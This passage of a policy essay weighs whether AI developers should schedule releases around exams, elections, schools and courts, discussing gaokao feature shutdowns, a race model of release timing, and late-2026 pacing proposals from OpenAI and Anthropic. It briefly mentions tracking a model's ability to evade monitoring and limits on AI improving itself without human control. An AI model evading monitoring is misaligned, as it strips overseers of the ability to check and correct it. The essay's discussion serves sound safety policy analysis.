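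Voting advice is harder to turn off than a photo function because it can come up anywhere in a conversation. In 2024, OpenAI tried to stop ChatGPT from recommending candidates even when users asked directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, in the 2026 mayoral primary and asked Anthropic's Claude for strategic options. Claude advised her to vote for Karen Bass instead of Nithya Raman. A company that wanted to prevent such advice would have to decide whether its chatbot could still explain tactical voting or compare the candidates' chances.

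### Promotions around exams

Companies also use the academic calendar to find customers. In April 2025, OpenAI made its paid ChatGPT Plus subscription free for college students in the United States and Canada until the end of May, which covered final exams at most of their universities. Later that month, Google offered American students more than a year of free access to its own paid plan. A student who signed up in April could use a better model for studying, but also for any essay or take-home exam due in May.

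These offers removed the price of a capability that anyone could already buy, at the time of year when students had most reason to use AI for coursework. A company that wanted to protect take-home exams could start such an offer in June with almost no loss to students' learning during the rest of the year, though it would probably attract fewer students.

After the gaokao, Chinese students use their scores to choose universities and courses, and Quark, Baidu and ByteDance's Douyin all offer AI advisers to help them. Xinhua reports that more than 10 million people used Baidu's adviser on 25 June 2025 alone. Companies that turned off a function in early June were therefore competing for many of the same students by the end of the month.

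### When turning off a function can work

Turning off a function works best when the period is short and known to everyone in advance, the company can separate the function from the rest of the product, nearly all suppliers take part, and few people run models on their own devices. The gaokao comes close to meeting most of these conditions. Its dates are national, solving a photographed question is a fairly distinct task, and a handful of domestic companies run the most popular apps.

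A supplier that leaves its features on matters less in an exam hall than elsewhere, because a candidate with a hidden phone has little time and may have only one or two apps installed. Someone at home can try one service after another until one works, as the Weibo user did by going back to ChatGPT.

Models on people's own devices are a more serious gap. A candidate can load a small open-weight model onto a phone before the exam and run it without a connection, so neither the jammers nor the companies' restrictions can stop it. Only the search at the door and the supervisors in the room can prevent its use. As such models improve, the restrictions will protect the exam less.

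Elections meet fewer of the conditions than exams do. Campaigns last for months, and many Americans vote early, so a company would have to keep a function off for weeks. Companies' participation is also uneven. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI and cites a report that its chatbot readily endorses candidates. Open-weight image and video generators would keep working regardless of what the companies agreed.

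Homework meets none of these conditions. Students do it throughout term, so a company would have to turn the function off for the whole school year. If that lasts 36 weeks, the function would be off for about 70% of the calendar year, compared with less than 0.3% for the gaokao. Many students would lose useful help with their studies. Xinhua interviewed a student in Tianjin, Wang Yuxin, who photographs questions she got wrong and asks an AI tool to explain them and write similar ones. A classmate who wants to copy the answer could send the same photo.

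If one app refused, the classmate could download another that evening, and open-weight models can already handle most homework. A company could have its app give hints instead of full solutions, which largely worked in the Turkish experiment. But the app would have to do this all year, and students who only wanted the answer could still get it elsewhere.

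## Should developers schedule releases around institutions?

Suppose a developer has a finished model and learns that a large take-home exam is ten days away. The developer would lose little by waiting two weeks, because people will probably use the model for many months. Some of the harm prevented by waiting would be permanent. An applicant who loses a university place to someone who cheated rarely gets it back. Harm from a release just before an election can also be permanent, because authorities hardly ever rerun one.

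The developer is also the only one that can act before a launch, because nobody outside the company and its testers knows what the model can do or when it will come out. An exam board, for example, can't protect itself. In the maths course example, an eight-week delay reduced the exam losses from 84 units to 31 even though the university did nothing.

This is the strongest case for scheduling, but it is narrow. It covers exams and polling days but not homework or lawsuits, and it assumes that students can't get the same help from an existing model.

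### Competition between developers

A developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models this as a race between two companies. Each improves its AI model over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first to release gets a larger share of the market.

In Qi's example, a model's quality after time t is 1 − e^(−t), so it approaches a maximum of 1. Companies discount profits by 10% per unit of time, and the first to release gets 70% of the market. A company without a rival would release at time 2.40, when quality has reached 0.91. A company with a rival can release early and take 70% of the market with a worse model, or let the rival go first and take 30% at time 2.40 with a better one. Going first becomes as profitable as waiting at time 0.38, when quality is 0.32. Neither company can count on going first if it waits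 longer than that. Once Qi includes the harm that unfinished models do to the public, the best release time for society is 2.64.

Adding companies makes early release more attractive. Qi fixes the leader's share at 70% and splits the remaining 30% among the others, so each new rival makes waiting less profitable. By the same calculation, the first release comes at 0.17 with three companies and at 0.08 with five.

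That result depends on how newcomers divide the market, because only the ratio between the leader's share and a follower's share affects the release date. If a third company took customers from the other two in proportion to their shares, the ratio would stay at 7 to 3 and the date wouldn't change. Qi also has both companies releasing together at 0.38, but with Qi's numbers each would earn more by letting the other go first (0.21 versus 0.15). It seems more likely that one company would release early and the other would wait, though in either case at least one company still has a reason to go early.

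Qi's race model assumes that better AI models do less harm, because the danger comes from rushing out an unsafe product. For schools the reverse is true, since a model that solves more problems does more damage to homework. Qi's results help explain why companies hurry, but they can't be used to determine how long a company should wait for schools.

AI developers appear to be racing. In November 2025, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within two weeks, shortly before final exams at American universities. Qi also notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training or delay releases if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued.

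Companies in Qi's model can escape the race by promising to wait, if everyone can see when a promise is broken and somebody punishes it. In the example, such promises move the release to 2.40 and do almost as much good as an ideal legal standard for quality. Promises about dates are easier to enforce than most because anyone can see when a product launches.

A compulsory waiting period can backfire. Suppose a law makes companies wait between declaring an AI system finished and releasing it, and bars them from changing it in the meantime. In Qi's theoretical model, companies declare the system finished sooner and release it on the same date as before, so the public gets a worse system. This problem disappears if companies may keep improving the system while they wait, which a hold for an exam would normally allow.

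If a ban on releases during exams covered only the first two weeks of May, companies might rush to release in late April, which is the worst time. To prevent this, the ban would have to begin several weeks before the exams.

Developers may not be free to agree on release dates by themselves, since competition law restricts how far rivals can coordinate the timing of their sales. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that some useful forms of coordination on slowing AI are legally challenging and will need government support. A government could set the dates itself, or exempt from competition law a public agreement that covers only a few named exams. The Chinese companies that restricted their apps during the gaokao acted at the same time, possibly after an informal official request.

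Competition is a weaker objection to delaying a release when the model is far ahead. Qi predicts that a company with a large lead will hold its model longer, while one with a small improvement will release quickly before rivals catch up. A small improvement also does little new harm to an exam, so there is less reason to delay it.

### Learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the best-known argument for releasing models early. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI with very broad abilities) to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated existing systems with unusual caution, as when it held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this policy iterative deployment and says one aim is to "give society time to adapt to changes".

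OpenAI and Toner both want society to have time to adapt, but Toner wants more of that time to come before a capability is widely available. OpenAI's argument is strong where the harm depends on people's habits, which are hard to study before a release. Long delays can also make each release a bigger change. If a developer skips one model and releases its successor six months later, schools have to adapt to two models' worth of change at once.

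Real use also gets institutions' attention. The committee on evidence rules started studying AI almost a year after ChatGPT came out, and there is little sign that schools prepared during the year when anyone could already use GPT-3.

But exposure to AI hasn't made institutions adapt quickly. More than three years after ChatGPT's launch, a third of American teachers still had no guidance on using AI in their work. Institutions can also learn a lot before a general release from private tests or from sample outputs, like those OpenAI published to help researchers build detectors for GPT-2.

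Iterative deployment mostly concerns the size of each step, so developers can still choose a convenient date. A company that releases a model every three months could move one launch by two weeks and still learn from use. OpenAI says it may limit a risky model to trusted users or release it only in constrained environments.

### The people who wait

A two-week delay makes little difference to each user, but a popular model has many users. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people would each save ten minutes a week by using a new model instead of the old one. With a two-week delay, they would lose about 33 million hours in total. If the delay protected the take-home exams of one million students, other users would together lose about 33 hours for each student. That might be worthwhile for a university entrance exam, but hardly for a mid-term essay.

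Less is lost by delaying a model that is only slightly better than the old one, but such a model also threatens the exam less. A developer can reduce the loss further by holding back only one feature or by delaying the launch in only one country.

Delaying releases can have more serious consequences than lost time. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that delays can slow the spread of life-saving innovations. They add that giving a model only to a select group creates a gap between people with access and people without it, and makes it hard for outsiders to check the developer's claims. Amodei, who now wants to slow AI development, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying a homework app by two weeks is unlikely to cause deaths, but a general slowdown lasting years might.

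### How many weeks are free

A global launch has to fit around many calendars. The table lists some of the main exams and all the national elections in five large countries in 2024. The dates for American university finals are typical, since each university sets its own.

| Country | Exams | National election |
|---|---|---|
| United States | University finals, 29 April–17 May and 9–20 December | 5 November |
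| India | CBSE school board exams, 15 February–2 April | 19 April–1 June |
| China | Gaokao, 7–10 June | None |
| Indonesia | University entrance test, 30 April–20 May | 14 February |
| Brazil | ENEM university entrance exam, 3 and 10 November | None |

The number of weeks left for releases depends on how much time developers keep clear around each event. The year had 52 full weeks, counting from Monday 1 January.

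| Weeks closed to releases | Weeks left |
|---|---|
| Weeks with an exam or election | 31 |
| The same, plus the four weeks before each event | 18 |
| The same, but ignoring the supervised national exams | 25 |
| Four weeks before every exam and 120 days before every election | 4 |
| Every week when schools are open in at least one of the countries | 0 |

A four-week run-up is probably the shortest that would help. It leaves 18 weeks open for releases, 15 of them between mid-June and the end of September. Ignoring elections wouldn't open any more weeks, because exams alone rule out the same ones.

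A longer run-up makes more sense for elections because campaigns last for months. The 120 days in the table come from California's law on deceptive election content. That window leaves only three weeks in early summer and the week of Christmas open for releases.

Developers can't protect homework by timing releases for school holidays, because countries schedule those holidays differently. Indian schools are open when American and Chinese schools close for the summer, and Chinese schools stay open over Christmas.

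Developers could reasonably ignore supervised exams when scheduling releases, because a new model makes little difference to candidates who can't use it during the exam. The remaining problem is unsupervised university work, which has no national timetable to plan around.

A company can avoid much of the conflict by launching hosted products country by country. For the United States alone, four-week run-ups would leave 34 weeks free. Developers can't stagger open weights this way, because anyone can download them anywhere. If every developer followed the global calendar, most new models would arrive in the summer, and many schools would face several at once in September.

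### Who decides whether an institution is ready

A developer that schedules releases around institutions has to choose which institutions' events to consider. It would probably favour those in its largest markets, or those most likely to complain. The developer knows its model well but not how long a school district takes to approve a new exam, and it makes more money if it concludes that the district is ready.

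Scheduling releases around elections is especially awkward because a delay may help one party, and the other will suspect that the company intended to help its opponent. Courts raise another conflict of interest. AI companies are often defendants, so they shouldn't decide how many new litigants the courts can handle.

Institutions aren't impartial about their own readiness. A school that could delay a model by declaring itself unready might never say it was ready. No one can speak for all of the roughly 13,000 school districts in the United States, though a national exam board or election commission could speak for itself.

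OpenAI writes that societies will have to find democratic ways of deciding on the trade-offs AI brings. Ee and Kraprayoon likewise think society should decide collectively which capabilities need restricted access. Neither gives a procedure for scheduling a launch. In one reasonable arrangement, the developer would disclose what a model can do and when it plans to release it. An affected institution, such as an exam board, could then reply with what it needs to change and how long that would take. The developer would make the final decision and publish its reasons.

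### Resilience instead of restriction

Slow adoption gives some institutions time to adapt, even if developers don't schedule releases around them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI changes the labour market slowly because companies first have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. They don't apply this argument to misuse, because an attacker can skip those steps.

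Slow adoption protects workplaces much better than it protects homework, because students can skip the steps that slow adoption at work. Courts are somewhere in between, since the number of people suing without a lawyer rose over a period of years.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose countering misuse with resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Restricting models relies on a single chokepoint. If open-weight models are only months behind, restriction delays access to similar capabilities by a few months at most, and one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could end that delay. A society that had relied on restriction alone would then be badly exposed.

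Their main example is software that searches programs for flaws. It has been far better than people at this for years, and anyone can download it, yet it became a core part of defence. They acknowledge that such transitions can be painful. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

Delaying one model protects an institution only against that model, while measures that build resilience work no matter which company releases the next one. For example, schools can move exams into a supervised hall, and courts can require lawyers to check their citations.

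This argument leaves room for some delays. Kapoor and Narayanan mainly oppose what they call extraordinary government action, meaning measures that restrict activity before any harm has occurred, burden companies that didn't cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. A company's choice to wait two weeks for an exam is much milder. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time.

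Their proposal is weak because it depends on somebody building the resilience. They admit that this requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government does badly. A few months' delay would barely help a court system that needs years to change a rule, so the slowness of institutions is a weak argument for longer delays. The slowest institutions have the most reason to start on changes that will work against any model, without waiting to see what developers do.

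### Five options compared

Changing the release date is only one way a developer can help institutions adapt. The options below differ mainly in how much the institution has to do for itself.

| Option | What the developer does | Institution it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the date | Waits days or weeks | Universities with take-home exams | Students may have a close substitute |
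| Advance notice | Names a date and shows what the model can do | School systems that can change their assessments | Schools may ignore it |
| Early access | Lets selected staff test the model | National exam boards and election authorities | Staff may lack time or authority to act |
| Limited feature | Turns off one function for a short time | Supervised national exams | Other suppliers may keep theirs on |
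| Slower sequence | Leaves more time between models | Courts and legislatures | Rivals have to slow down too |

Moving the release date requires the least of the institution. It helps a university whose students are about to take unsupervised exams, provided the new model can do something existing ones can't, but it does almost nothing for a court.

Developers can give advance notice without delaying the product, though rivals will learn what is coming and customers may put off buying. To be useful to a school system, the notice should include a firm release date and examples of the model's answers to real assignments.

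Early access suits a national exam board because a small team can test the exam papers that many schools use. Election authorities could use it to hear what fake recordings of candidates might sound like. They would also need a contact at the developer, because the two sides communicated poorly before the 2026 midterms. The developer risks leaks and has to pay for support.

Turning off a feature suits a short national exam like the gaokao. An election authority could ask for a similar polling-day limit on answers about results.

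Releasing models less often is the only option that routinely gives courts and legislatures more time, and it is the most demanding for developers. If an institution takes eight months to adapt, extending the interval between models from three months to six means that one new model arrives before it finishes instead of two. Even with six months between models, several generations of AI would arrive while a court system wrote a new evidence rule.

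Developers can combine these options. A developer that finishes a much more capable model in April could give exam boards access immediately, announce a release date in late June and publish the model's answers to old exam papers. American universities would finish their spring exams before the release and have the summer to change their autumn ones. But everyone else would wait about two months for the model, so this would make sense only for an unusually large improvement.

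### The pacing proposals of late 2026

Developers have recently become much more willing to discuss slowing down, but not to fit school or court calendars. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says frontier companies should agree on shared safety principles, and OpenAI's *AI policy window* asks for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

OpenAI made its most specific proposal on 30 November 2026. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. According to Constantin, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its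 most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely next words, so lower is better. Researchers calculate it from the model's prediction error, called the loss, after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure the week before.

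Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when it is rewarded for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

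Kaplan's other objections are that companies could respond by changing their training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that AI's share of the work of building new models, and progress in monitoring them, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

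*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators embedded in each company, limit how far AI can improve itself without people in control, and pace progress at the frontier. As a first voluntary step, Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for research on improving AI until 14 days after training it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models remain before AI reaches a dangerous level, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. They apply to Anthropic's own research, so they would not give a school any notice or delay the public release.

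The wider proposals could help institutions indirectly if they lengthen the time between models. Amodei says slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate about how to use AI. But a limit on superintelligence would do little about homework or simple lawsuits, because existing models can already handle both. Companies could also keep releasing cheaper or more convenient products below the limit, and a free app that reads worksheets may affect schools more than a better research model.

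No major developer appears to have published a policy that makes the readiness of schools, courts or election authorities a condition of release. OpenAI's *Our principles* comes closest. It says the company expects periods when it must work with governments and others to solve serious "alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further". That statement could cover an unprepared school system, but it doesn't name any institution or say who would decide that a problem was solved. Mira Murati's remark about Sora and the 2024 election was more specific, but it concerned one product and one year.

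United Nations University's *The Great AI Release* argues that regulation, AI literacy programmes and systems for verifying content should have been in place before AI was widely released. The essay also concedes that open models and competition made it impractical to keep AI within institutions. A developer that made release depend on such measures would have to define them narrowly enough to be achievable, for instance by waiting until a named exam board had tested its papers.
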